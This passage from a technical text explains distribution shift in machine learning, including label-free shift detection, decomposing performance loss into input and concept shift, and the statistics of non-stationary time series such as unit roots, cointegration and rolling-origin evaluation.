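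The calculation assumes that any increase in the share of unsure but correct predictions is no larger than the share of confident but wrong ones. Schirmer and colleagues reset the threshold after every update by checking the adapted network on the labelled examples. This helps catch a collapsed network, which is confident but makes many mistakes on those examples. In their experiments, the alarm reliably detected harmful changes and raised no false alarms. It can still miss a change in the labelling rule, because the network may remain confident and still be right on the old examples while its answers to new inputs become wrong.

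## Telling a change in the inputs from a change in the labelling rule

An alarm that uses no labels from the test distribution can miss a change in the labelling rule, however well it is designed. In the earlier example of the cat and dog classifier, swapping every label leaves the pictures unchanged, so the alarm goes off equally often with and without the swap. An alarm with a 5% false alarm rate therefore detects the swap only 5% of the time, no matter how much unlabelled data it uses.

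If P(x) also changes, an alarm can detect that the inputs are different, but it can't establish that P(y|x) has stayed the same. The reason is the same one that kept the two clinics in the fever example from telling which of them was right.

### An experiment with tabular foundation models

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, demonstrated this on tabular foundation models. These are large networks that developers train once, on a huge number of tables, and that people then apply to new tables without changing the parameters. The user supplies some labelled rows and some unlabelled ones, and the network predicts the missing labels in a single pass. Nguyen and colleagues studied prior-fitted networks (PFNs), such as TabPFN and TabICL, which learn from millions of synthetic tables. A PFN approximates the Bayesian prediction

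p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ,

where D is the set of labelled rows and θ is a process that could have generated the table. Processes that fit the labelled rows better count for more in the average. In each synthetic table, the labelled and unlabelled rows come from the same process, so the network makes its predictions as if there were no shift.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their label-free detector, CALD, on ten data sets with two artificial shifts. They created a concept shift by permuting the class labels of the test examples without changing the inputs, and a label shift by resampling the test examples to change the class frequencies. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random shifted batch gets a score that points more strongly to a shift than a random unshifted batch does, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

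| Data set | AUROC, no shift | AUROC, label shift | AUROC, concept shift | Accuracy change under concept shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.51 | −64.9 |
| Waterbirds | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.56 | −98.2 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | −82.7 |
| Covertype | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 | −87.2 |

Across the ten data sets, the concept shift lowered accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of them, AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value without a shift. Covertype was the exception because the sampling procedure had slightly changed the inputs too. Label shift was easy to detect on seven data sets, since changing the class frequencies usually changes the mix of inputs. It was hard to detect on Bank Marketing, where the inputs of the two classes are similar. Each figure comes from only two runs, but any label-free detector, not just CALD, would fail to detect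 concept shift.

### Harmful and benign input shifts

Label-free tests also raise alarms when the model still performs well. The earlier model errs on 10% of the young and 30% of the old, and its training population is 80% young. If everyone in the test population is young, P(x) has changed, but the error rate falls from 14% to 10%. If everyone is old, it rises to 30%. Nguyen and colleagues call an input shift harmful if it lowers accuracy by more than about 4.8 points, a margin based on sampling error, and benign otherwise.

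CALD (calibrated anchor-loss disagreement) is meant to react mainly to harmful shifts. It works as follows:

1. The user sets aside some labelled examples from the training distribution, called the anchor set, and records the model's predictions on a batch of unlabelled test inputs.
2. Fifty gradient steps adjust the last part of the network. They reward correct predictions on the anchor set and also reward predictions on the batch that contradict the recorded ones.
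3. The user measures the loss on the anchor set and compares it with the losses from 50 earlier runs on batches known to follow the training distribution. The alarm goes off if the new loss is among the lowest 5%.

A low loss is the warning sign because, when the batch is very different from the anchor set, the network can change its predictions on the batch without much effect on its predictions on the anchor set. If the two are similar, training the network to contradict its predictions on the batch also spoils its predictions on the anchor set, so the loss on the anchor set stays high. When nothing has changed, the false alarm rate is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%, provided the user fixes all settings in advance.

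Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 data sets, seven with harmful shifts and seven with benign ones. With the better of two foundation models for each data set, CALD detected at least 99% of the shifted batches on six of the seven harmful data sets. With TabPFN alone, it detected just 19% of batches on tumour slides and 46% on Waterbirds. On four of the benign data sets, again with the better model, it raised no alarm at least 92% of the time, but it gave a false alarm on nearly every batch from Bank Marketing. A test based on the distance that kernel mean matching minimises also detected most harmful shifts, but it gave a false alarm on every batch from five of the seven benign data sets.

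The remaining false alarms are hard to avoid without labels. An input shift is harmful if more inputs now fall where the model is wrong, and unlabelled inputs do not show where that is. The model's confidence can partly substitute for labels. When Nguyen and colleagues also required average confidence to fall before raising an alarm, the share of harmless shifts that correctly raised no alarm with TabPFN rose from 50% to 83%, while the share of harmful shifts detected fell only from 80% to 77%. This check fails if the model is confident and wrong.

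### What a small labelled sample adds

A few test labels can reveal a drastic change in the labelling rule. If the labels have flipped and a model's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 10%, the model will get about nine of the first ten labelled cases wrong. Under the old rule, it would make nine or more errors in only about one in 100 million samples of ten.

Detecting a smaller change takes more labels, and the learner must also allow for any change in the inputs. In the earlier example where the model comes to err on 40% of old people instead of 30%, the weighted estimate of the test error is 26%, but the true error is 34%. With 200 labelled test cases, the observed error rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so an 8-point gap between it and the weighted estimate would usually be clear. This comparison tests the covariate shift assumption directly, but it is reliable only if the weights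 are accurate.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the two labelling rules only on inputs that are reasonably common in both distributions. Their method, distribution shift decomposition (DISDE), defines a shared distribution whose density s(x) is proportional to

p_train(x) p_test(x) / ( p_train(x) + p_test(x) ).

This is high only where both densities are high. Let r_train(x) be the model's expected loss at x under the training rule, and r_test(x) its expected loss there under the test rule. The increase in loss from training to test is the sum of three differences, where E_s is an average over the shared distribution:

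| Difference | What it measures | Example (points) |
|---|---|---|
| E_s( r_train ) − E_train( r_train ) | Inputs common to both distributions are harder than typical training inputs | 20 − 14 = 6 |
| E_s( r_test ) − E_s( r_train ) | The labelling rule has changed on the shared inputs | 25 − 20 = 5 |
| E_test( r_test ) − E_s( r_test ) | Inputs that are rare or absent in training are harder than the shared ones | 34 − 25 = 9 |

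The last column uses the example of the young and the old, with the changed labelling rule for the old. The shared population is half young and half old, so the model's error rate on it is 20% under the training rule and 25% under the test rule.

Nobody can sample from the shared distribution, so the learner reweights the two real samples to resemble it. If they are equally large, a classifier that separates training from test inputs supplies the weights. Each training example counts in proportion to P(test|x), and each test example in proportion to P(train|x). In a training sample of 1,000, the 800 young people have P(test|x) = 0.2 and the 200 old people have P(test|x) = 0.8, so each group has a total weight of 160. If a share α of the pooled inputs comes from the test sample, the learner divides both kinds of weight by

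(1 − α) P(test|x) + α P(train|x)

to correct for unequal sample sizes. With equal samples, the weights can't exceed 1, unlike density ratios.

Only the last two differences require test labels, and they require fewer than training a new model would. In the example, 500 labelled test cases give the middle difference a standard error of about 2 points, if there are plenty of held-out training examples. With 100 test cases the standard error is nearly 5 points, as large as the difference. Cai and colleagues show how to compute confidence intervals, including when the classifier's probabilities are estimates.

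The split between the three parts is partly a convention. The new rule raises the model's error rate on old people by 10 points. They make up half of the shared population, so DISDE attributes 5 points to the labelling rule. But they make up 80% of the test population, where the new rule adds 8 points, and DISDE counts the other 3 in the last difference. If the training data had contained no old people, the shared population would be entirely young and the middle difference would be zero. A small middle difference is therefore weak evidence about the labelling rule for inputs missing from the training data. The difference can also be small because the new rule raises the error on some inputs and lowers it on others.

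DISDE also works with a network's learned features instead of raw inputs. Cai and colleagues used this to study why DANN, the domain-adversarial method from the previous section, failed to beat ordinary training on satellite images. For an ordinary network, most of the extra loss came from changes in the distribution of the features. DANN reduced that part, as intended, but the relation between its features and the labels changed much more between training and test than it did for the ordinary network, which cancelled the benefit.

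### How often the rule changes in real tables

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used DISDE to find out which kind of shift harms performance most in practice. Their benchmark, WhyShift, contains five tabular data sets. Three come from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, and are used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, has public health insurance or has recently moved. The other two concern the severity of traffic accidents and the length of taxi rides. Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods on seven main shifts and trained more than 86,000 model configurations.

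| Task and shift | Accuracy drop (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² between training and test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
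| Health insurance in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income in California, young to old | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The first and last rows show almost the same drop in accuracy, but the causes differ. In the first, people with the same recorded characteristics have different chances of earning over $50,000 in California and Puerto Rico. In the last, everyone lives in California, but people up to the age of 25 make up 80% of the training data and 20% of the test data. Liu and colleagues constructed this shift because none of the natural shifts between places was mainly a covariate shift.

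The last column shows how well a model's accuracy on the training distribution predicts its accuracy on the test distribution, across all methods and settings. When a change in the inputs caused most of the drop in accuracy, models that did well before the shift tended to do well after it. When the labelling rule had changed, this relationship was much weaker, so comparing models on held-out training data is a poor way to choose between them.

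In one passage, the paper attributes 80% of the pairs of training and test distributions with drops of more than 8 points primarily to concept shift. In another, it reports that concept shift accounts for over half of the drop in 87.2% of these pairs, and for over 60% of the drop in 70.2%. Both passages put the number of such pairs at 169, but this seems to be a mistake, because Liu and colleagues also give 169 as the number of all possible pairs in their settings, and neither 87.2% nor 70.2% of 169 is a whole number. The percentages would fit 41 and 33 pairs out of 47. Concept shift dominates by any of these figures, but the evidence may rest on far fewer than 169 pairs.

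Liu and colleagues expanded the benchmark to eight data sets, 172 pairs and 45 methods in an August 2025 revision. Concept shift was again the most common kind of shift, and methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

Most of the original 169 pairs compare American states using census data, so the results mainly describe differences between places. The one shift over time in the table was mostly a change in the inputs. The finding that four out of five shifts are concept shifts may therefore not hold for medical records or bank data.

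### Missing variables, images and text

Liu and colleagues suspect that concept shift is common in tabular data because important variables are missing, as smoking was in the rehabilitation centre example. A census table does not record every economic or political condition that affects income, and these conditions differ between places.

Liu and colleagues tested this explanation on the shift from California to Puerto Rico. The affected people were mostly college graduates in fields such as business, education and law, where language matters. English is the main language in California and Spanish in Puerto Rico, but the data set had no column for language skills. When they added each person's English proficiency from the survey, the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points. The same column made no significant difference for the shift from California to South Dakota, so the variables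 a data set needs depend on the population where the model will be used.

Images and text should suffer less from this problem, because the input usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, studied 7,650 pairs in three tabular data sets and also concluded that concept shift is more common in tables and input shift more common in images. Two of the researchers also worked on WhyShift, so this support is not fully independent. The differently labelled collections of facial expressions in the previous section are one exception.

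### Foundation models on natural shifts

The data sets in WhyShift show how conventional methods perform under shift. Tabular foundation models can be tested on the tasks in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), which provides 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from areas such as finance, health and education, each with a built-in shift. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine foundation models on three of these tasks in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*.

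Loza and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. It generally fell after the shift, by between 0.003 and 0.060. It fell most in predicting high levels of lead in children's blood, where the training and test groups differed in household poverty, and least in predicting who votes, where the test group lived in the American South. Loza and colleagues write that every model got worse on every task, but they also report that some improved slightly. Models that did better before the shift also tended to do better after it.

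The results for the third task, predicting whether people repay a home loan, are hard to interpret. Loza and colleagues describe its shift as a label shift. But under a pure label shift, the expected area under the ROC curve stays the same for a fixed set of scores, because it depends only on how the scores are distributed within each class. Any real loss must therefore have another cause. Some of the measured loss may also be due to chance, because the sample from the training distribution had only 278 rows, which gives a standard error of at least 0.03 for an area of about 0.72.

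Developers can also train a foundation model to handle changing data. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) trains the network on synthetic tables whose generating process changes over time. Nguyen and colleagues tested this version on their 14 data sets and found it on average 1.4 points less accurate on the shifted data, and 2.2 points less accurate where the shift was harmful. All the harmful shifts remained harmful. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since many of these shifts, such as a change from one style of picture to another, have nothing to do with time, but it shows that preparing a network for one family of shifts can make it worse on others.

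### Choosing a remedy

The three parts of DISDE call for different remedies. Cai and colleagues illustrated this by predicting from census data whether people have a job.

| Training data | Test data | Main cause of the loss | Remedy | Test accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people up to 25 | General population | Inputs, many of them present in training | Reweight the training examples | 69% to 80% |
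| West Virginia, without education | Maryland | Labelling rule | Record education | 61% to 70% |
| Only people up to 25 | General population | Inputs absent from training | Collect labels from all ages | 66% to 73% |

Cai and colleagues created these shifts themselves, so they knew the cause of each before running the diagnosis. Real shifts often have several causes, and a cause that DISDE finds may have no practical remedy. The language column in the Puerto Rico example was available only because the survey already included a question about language.

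It is also worth checking whether a better model is possible at all. DISDE explains why the loss rose, but some of the increase may be unavoidable, for instance because older people's employment is harder to predict. Liu and colleagues use a measure called relative regret:

(test error of the current model) / (lowest test error in the model class) − 1.

Suppose the current model has a test error of 34%. If retraining on plentiful test labels could reduce the error to 26%, the relative regret is 0.31. If the best model of the same type also has an error of 34%, the relative regret is zero, and neither reweighting nor more labels will help, so only better inputs or a different type of model could reduce the error. Relative regret was small in five commonly used comparisons between demographic groups, such as training on white men and testing on non-white women, which suggests that the labelling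 rule was similar for the two groups in each comparison.

When the rule has changed and nobody can identify or record the missing variable, the remaining option is to collect labels from the test distribution. Liu and colleagues propose collecting them mainly from the part of the population where the rule has changed most. To find it, they fit one model to the training data and another to the labelled test data, weighting both samples to resemble the shared distribution. They then fit a small decision tree to predict how much the two models' predictions differ. Its branches give simple descriptions of the groups with the largest differences, such as college graduates in certain occupations who work full time.

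If such a group makes up 10% of the population, 250 random labels include about 25 from the group, while a targeted sample includes 250. Targeting reduces the standard error of an estimated 50% rate within the group from about 10 points to about 3. For Puerto Rico, all five types of model that Liu and colleagues tried improved more in accuracy when they added 250 labelled people from the affected group than when they added 250 random ones. But the search for the group also uses labelled test data. Liu and colleagues had 4,000 examples from Puerto Rico and South Dakota, and someone with that many labels could simply train on all of them. The method is more useful when a small first sample can guide a larger second one.

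Other methods try to avoid collecting labels by making a model robust in advance. Distributionally robust optimisation did well on some of the seven shifts in WhyShift and badly on others. Methods that balance groups or enforce fairness did about as well as the ordinary tree-based model they were built on. Another approach predicts only from variables that cause the outcome, because their relation to it should be more stable. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) found no practical way to gain accuracy from causal methods on many tabular data sets, and concluded that such data rarely satisfy the theory's assumptions.

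Even a labelled test sample too small for training can help choose a model. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing each method's settings on the shift from California to Puerto Rico. Three rules that used only California data gave similar results, but choosing by accuracy on labelled examples from Puerto Rico did substantially better, both for tree-based models and for distributionally robust optimisation.

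## What non-stationarity does to learning from time series

The methods so far compare one training distribution with one test distribution. A time series, such as daily prices or monthly hospital admissions, may have a different distribution at every step, and the forecaster has to predict a period for which no data exist yet.

### Stationarity and four ways of failing it

A process is strictly stationary if the joint distribution of any run of values, (yₜ, …, yₜ₊ₖ), is the same wherever the run starts. *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning* (Pagliaro and Anzalone, 2026) defines weak stationarity, which requires only that the mean of yₜ is constant, its variance is finite and constant, and the covariance between yₜ and yₜ₊ₖ depends only on the gap k. A strictly stationary series with finite variance is also weakly stationary, but a weakly stationary series may not be strictly stationary.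 For example, suppose daily values are independent, with a standard normal distribution on weekdays and an equal chance of being 1 or −1 at weekends. The mean and variance are the same every day, but the distribution is different at weekends.

The values of a stationary series can depend on each other. For example, let yₜ = 0.9yₜ₋₁ + eₜ, where eₜ, here and in the examples below, is independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Once the effect of its starting value has died out, this series is stationary with a variance of about 5.3, and neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9.

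| Failure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic trend | yₜ = a + bt + eₜ | With b = 0.1, the mean rises by 100 over 1,000 steps |
| Unit root (random walk) | yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + eₜ | The variance of the level grows from 1 to 1,000 over 1,000 steps |
| Changing variance | yₜ = σₜeₜ | σₜ is 1 in a calm market and 3 in a crisis |
| Structural break | yₜ = m + eₜ before some date, m′ + eₜ after it | A new sensor moves the average reading from 0 to 10 |

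Seasonality, a pattern that repeats every day or year, also makes the mean change over time. Forecasters often remove it by subtracting from each value the value one season earlier.

Trends and unit roots are easy to confuse. The random walk with drift yₜ = 0.1 + yₜ₋₁ + eₜ has a unit root, meaning that the coefficient on yₜ₋₁ is exactly 1. It rises by 0.1 per step on average, like the trend in the table. But a shock to the trend series affects only one step, while a shock to the random walk shifts every later value. If the forecaster knows both formulas, the error of a forecast 100 steps ahead has a standard deviation of 1 for the trend and 10 for the random walk.

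The two also need different treatment. Subtracting the trend line makes the trend series stationary but leaves the other series wandering. Differencing, which replaces each value with its change yₜ − yₜ₋₁, makes both series stationary, but it doubles the noise variance of the trend series because each change contains two shocks, eₜ − eₜ₋₁. For other cases, Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, list the classical tools of estimating the dates of abrupt breaks and letting a model's coefficients vary smoothly when the change is gradual.

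### Why two distributions are not enough

A training series of 1,000 steps may contain only one draw from each of 1,000 distributions. Estimating a density ratio also requires a sample of test inputs, which isn't available when those inputs lie in the future. If the inputs are past values, the forecaster knows the input for the next prediction but can infer very little about a distribution from it. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, call learning in this setting hopeless without further assumptions, because the next distribution may be unrelated to the earlier ones. In practice, forecasters assume that distributions change gradually or only occasionally.

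Neighbouring observations are also dependent, so each one adds less information than an independent observation would. For estimating the mean of yₜ = 0.9yₜ₋₁ + eₜ, n observations are as informative as about n × (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9) independent ones, so 1,000 are equivalent to about 53. Unequal weights reduce this number further. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the usual way to extend learning theory to dependent data, which is to divide the series into nearly independent blocks and use the number of blocks as the sample size.

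Finally, the rule that links past to future can change. Some forecasting research assumes it doesn't. For example, *Dynamic TMoE* (2026) assumes covariate shift in its error bound and calls this appropriate for time series. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, simulated series that violate the assumption. In one, the coefficient on yₜ₋₁ is 0.9, flips to −0.9 for 1,000 steps and then flips back. Single values have the same distribution under both rules, so checking the distribution of yₜ₋₁ alone would not reveal the change. A model that kept using 0.9 after the flip would have a mean squared error about 18 times the noise variance.

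In another series, the coefficient drifts from 1 to −1. Each input is an earlier output of the same rule, so the inputs and the rule change together. The covariate shift assumption is harder to defend when the rule generates the inputs.

### The levels of a random walk

A random walk that starts at 0 and takes unit-variance steps has a variance of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 31.6 after 1,000 steps. If a model trains on these 1,000 steps, the level 100 steps later has about a 20% chance of falling outside the range of training levels, and the level 1,000 steps later has about a 50% chance. When the level is outside that range, there is no overlap with the training data, so there are no training examples at that level to weight.

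Knowing the distributions exactly would not help much. The level is normal with variance 1,000 at step 1,000 and variance 2,000 at step 2,000. The first standard deviation is 1/√2 times the second, which is just low enough to make the mean squared weight infinite.

A random walk satisfies the covariate shift assumption exactly, because the next level is always the current one plus a standard normal step. A linear model that predicts yₜ from yₜ₋₁ is well specified, so it can extrapolate without importance weights. A tree-based model trained on levels would predict a constant outside the training range.

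Differencing removes the problem for both kinds of model. The changes yₜ − yₜ₋₁ have a standard normal distribution throughout, so a model of changes has the same data distribution in training and in use. Adding the predicted change to the last level gives a forecast of the next level. For a pure random walk, however, the changes are unpredictable, and the best forecast is the last level. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, note that this "no change" forecast is often adequate for economic series and that researchers use it as a benchmark.

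### Relations that are not there

Granger and Newbold were mainly concerned that regressions between the levels of unrelated series tend to look convincing. They generated independent random walks of length 50, regressed one walk on up to five others, and tested the hypothesis of no relation at the 5% level. They did this 100 times for each number of regressors, with both the levels and the changes of the series. A sound test would reject the hypothesis in about 5% of runs.

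| Regressors | Rejections, levels | Average corrected R², levels | Rejections, changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 | 2% |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 6% |

The test fails because its standard error assumes independent errors, but the residuals here wander as the series do. In a separate set of 100 runs with one regressor, the absolute t-statistic averaged 4.5, when it should have averaged 0.8. Granger and Newbold calculated that a coefficient would need a t-statistic of 11.2, instead of the usual 2, to count as significant.

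More data makes this worse. Phillips proved in 1986 that the t-statistic in such a regression grows without limit as the sample grows (Giles, 2015).

Granger and Newbold also cite a published regression of British consumption on the money stock and autonomous expenditure for 1947–1962. Its corrected R² was 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in changes. A learner who screens thousands of candidate series by their correlation with the target would find many such relations and have no reason to expect them to hold in the next period.

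### What differencing discards

Granger and Newbold suggested building models with both levels and changes and interpreting the results together, rather than differencing everything. The levels are worth keeping because some relations between them are real.

Suppose the price of wheat in city A follows a random walk. The price in city B equals A's price plus a gap, and trade between the cities halves the gap each day, apart from new noise:

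gapₜ = 0.5 gapₜ₋₁ + vₜ.

Both prices have unit roots, but the gap between them is stationary. Economists call series cointegrated when each has a unit root but some combination of them is stationary.

If wheat costs 100 in A and 106 in B, the expected gap is 3 tomorrow and less than 0.01 in ten days. A's price is not expected to change, so B's is expected to fall by 3 tomorrow. Differencing discards the gap, which is the only useful predictor in this example, so a model that uses only the latest price changes would make the same forecast whether B's price was 106 or 100.

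An error-correction model keeps it. In the general form that Chen and Wang give, yₜ is a list of series, Δ stands for a one-step change, and

Δyₜ = αβ′yₜ₋₁ + Γ₁Δyₜ₋₁ + Γ₂Δyₜ₋₂ + … + eₜ.

The product β′yₜ₋₁ gives the stationary combinations, α sets how fast each series responds to them, and the Γ matrices describe short-run effects. For the wheat prices, β′y is B's price minus A's, and α is 0 for A and −0.5 for B. Chen and Wang point out that a model in differences alone is misspecified for cointegrated series, and that neural forecasters can have the same flaw if their design leaves out the long-run relation.

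A regression can have a high R² whether the series are cointegrated or the relation is spurious, but the residuals are stationary in the first case and non-stationary in the second. Economists therefore test the residuals for a unit root. They use stricter thresholds than for an ordinary series because the coefficients are fitted to minimize the residuals' variance.

### Unit-root tests

The Dickey–Fuller test fits the regression

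Δyₜ = c + δyₜ₋₁ + eₜ.

If δ is 0, the series is a random walk, possibly with drift. If δ is slightly negative, the series tends to return to its mean. The null hypothesis is a unit root, δ = 0, and the test rejects it if the t-statistic of δ is low enough. The usual tables do not apply under this null hypothesis, so the 5% threshold in large samples is about −2.86 instead of −1.64.

The KPSS test (named after Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin) starts from the opposite null hypothesis. It models the series as the sum of a constant or trend, a random walk and stationary noise (Kagalwala, 2022, *kpsstest*). The null hypothesis is that the steps of the random walk have zero variance, which leaves a stationary series. The test subtracts the mean or trend and computes running sums of the residuals. If there is a random walk, the residuals stay on one side of zero for long stretches and the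 running sums become large. In large samples, the 5% threshold for the resulting statistic is 0.461 if the test subtracts a mean and 0.148 if it subtracts a trend.

The choice of null hypothesis matters because a test rejects it only when the evidence against it is strong. Kwiatkowski, Phillips and Schmidt (1991), in *Testing the Null Hypothesis of Stationarity*, argued that this could explain why earlier studies had found unit roots in most economic series. The data may have contained too little information to reject one. For example, in the series yₜ = 0.95yₜ₋₁ + eₜ, a shock loses half its effect in about 14 steps, whereas in a random walk it never fades. With 100 observations of the first series, the Dickey–Fuller test usually fails to reject a unit root.

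| | KPSS does not reject stationarity | KPSS rejects stationarity |
|---|---|---|
| Dickey–Fuller rejects a unit root | Evidence for a stationary series | Neither model fits well; a break is one possible reason |
| Dickey–Fuller does not reject a unit root | Too little information to decide | Evidence for a unit root |

In simulations, Amano and van Norden (1992), in *Unit-Root Tests and the Burden of Proof*, found that using the KPSS test alongside standard unit-root tests may lead to fewer wrong conclusions than using the standard tests alone. However, Kagalwala notes that the original KPSS test too often rejects stationarity for series whose neighbouring values are highly correlated, and the Dickey–Fuller test also has trouble with these series.

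### When a break passes for a unit root

Suppose a series has 100 independent observations with variance 1, and the mean is 0 for the first 50 and 10 for the rest. Each value helps predict the next because it shows which half of the series the value is in. Regressing yₜ on yₜ₋₁ gives a coefficient of about 0.94, and the Dickey–Fuller statistic is about −1.7, too weak to reject a unit root. Within either half, the coefficient is close to 0 and the statistic is about −7.

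Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that standard tests can fail to reject a unit root, even with unlimited data, when the series is stationary around a trend with a single break. He derived tests that allow for a break and applied them to 14 American economic series, most of which earlier work had found to have unit roots. After allowing for a drop in level at the 1929 crash, he rejected a unit root in 11 of the 14. He also rejected a unit root in postwar national product after allowing for slower growth from 1973.

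Perron's conclusion depends on treating the crash and the slowdown as events from outside the process. If such shocks are part of how an economy normally behaves, a model that excludes them will make the future look more predictable than it is. But if Perron is right, some earlier studies overstated how long shocks to national product last, according to *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses*.

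The mistake also affects forecasts. In the example with 100 observations, someone who mistakes the break for a unit root would predict the last value, with a mean squared error of 2. Someone who recognises the break would predict the average since the break, and with 50 observations to average, the error would be 1.02.

### Random splits and rolling-origin evaluation

Evaluating a model on a random split of a time series can hide such mistakes. Suppose a flexible model uses the date as its input, and one value of a random walk is held out while its neighbours are in the training data. If the walk's steps have a standard deviation of 1, the midpoint between the neighbours predicts the missing value with a standard error of 0.71, while a forecast 25 steps ahead has a standard error of 5. The random split measures how well the model fills gaps, which is much easier than predicting the future.

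Overlapping targets cause a similar leak. If the target is the price change over the next 25 days, the targets for two neighbouring days share 24 of their 25 daily changes. A random split puts many of these near-duplicates on opposite sides of the divide between training and test data. It also lets the model train on data from after a break. If the mean jumps at step 900 of 1,000, a random training set of 800 steps contains about 80 from after the jump, but a forecaster at step 900 would have none.

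Despite these leaks, a random split may be fairly accurate if the series is stationary and the model uses only past values and leaves independent errors, because each held-out label then contains a new shock. But this assumes much of what the evaluation is supposed to check.

Rolling-origin evaluation always trains on the past and tests on the future. Kuznetsov and Mohri used this version on series of 3,000 steps:

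1. Choose an origin t, starting at step 750. Train the model with each candidate setting on steps 1 to t − 25.
2. Select the setting with the lowest error on steps t − 24 to t.
3. Retrain with that setting on all the data up to t, and measure the error on the next 25 steps.
4. Move the origin forward by 25 steps and repeat, then average the test errors over all origins.

Every step that learns from data, including estimating trends and scales, must use only data available at the forecast origin. If targets cover several steps, the training set must also leave out examples whose targets extend past the origin. The resulting average covers only past forecasts, so it doesn't show how the model would handle a kind of break that has not happened yet, and many good early results may hide a recent decline.

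### Discrepancy instead of identical distributions

Learning theory can do without identical distributions if it has some other limit on how different the future may be. Kuznetsov and Mohri use a quantity called discrepancy. Suppose a forecaster has seen n examples and gives example t a weight qₜ, with weights that sum to 1. For a model f, let Lₜ(f) be its expected loss at step t, given everything that happened before t. The discrepancy is

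disc(q) = the maximum over all models f in the class of ( Lₙ₊₁(f) − Σ qₜLₜ(f) ).

The discrepancy is the largest amount by which any available model's next expected loss can exceed the weighted average of its past expected losses. It is 0 if all examples come independently from one distribution.

The discrepancy depends on the models and the loss as well as on the series. For a random walk whose steps have variance 1, models that predict yₜ₋₁ + c for a constant c have an expected squared error of 1 + c² at every step, so the discrepancy is 0 although the series is non-stationary. Models that predict byₜ₋₁, with b between 0 and 1, have an expected squared error of 1 + (1 − b)²yₜ₋₁², which depends on the current level. If the walk has reached 40 and the weighted average of its past squared levels is 500, the discrepancy is 1,600 − 500 = 1,100, which occurs at b = 0. Modelling changes instead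 of levels therefore removes the non-stationarity that matters for prediction.

For losses between 0 and M, Kuznetsov and Mohri prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

next expected loss ≤ weighted past loss + disc(q) + 2a + M √(Σqₜ²) × √( 2 log(N/δ) ).

Here N measures the complexity of the model class at a resolution a > 0. The quantity 1/Σqₜ² is the effective sample size of the weights. Giving more weight to recent examples usually lowers both the discrepancy and the effective sample size, so the forecaster has to balance the two. The theorem does not require the series to be stationary or its distant values to be nearly independent.

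The discrepancy involves the next step, which nobody has observed, so estimating it takes a further assumption. Kuznetsov and Mohri assume that the last s steps resemble the next one. They estimate the discrepancy between those steps and the weighted past, and add a remainder of at most

(s + 1)Mγ/2,

where γ is the largest change in distribution from one step to the next, in total variation distance. With s = 20, M = 1 and γ = 0.001, the remainder is at most 0.0105. They also cite a lower bound by Barve and Long for classifying independent examples from a drifting distribution. The error there is at least of order (dγ)^(1/3), where d is the VC dimension of the model class, so steady drift limits accuracy however long the series is.

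Kuznetsov and Mohri built a forecaster that learns a model and the weights on time steps together, penalising weight on steps that differ from the last 20. They compared it with ARIMA, the standard family of linear models for differenced series. The table gives mean squared errors, in thousandths, on simulated series where yₜ = (coefficient) × yₜ₋₁ + noise. The noise alone contributes 2.5 to the error.

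| Coefficient on the previous value | True discrepancies | Estimated discrepancies | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips between 0.9 and −0.9 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| Drifts from 1 to −1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Switches between −0.5 and 0.9 at random times | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Always −0.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

The estimated version beat ARIMA whenever the rule changed, but had a higher error when the rule stayed the same. It did significantly better than ARIMA on five of eight real series, with an error 78% lower for silver prices and 2% to 10% lower for the other four. ARIMA was fitted to the whole history each time, so some of the advantage may come simply from forgetting old data.

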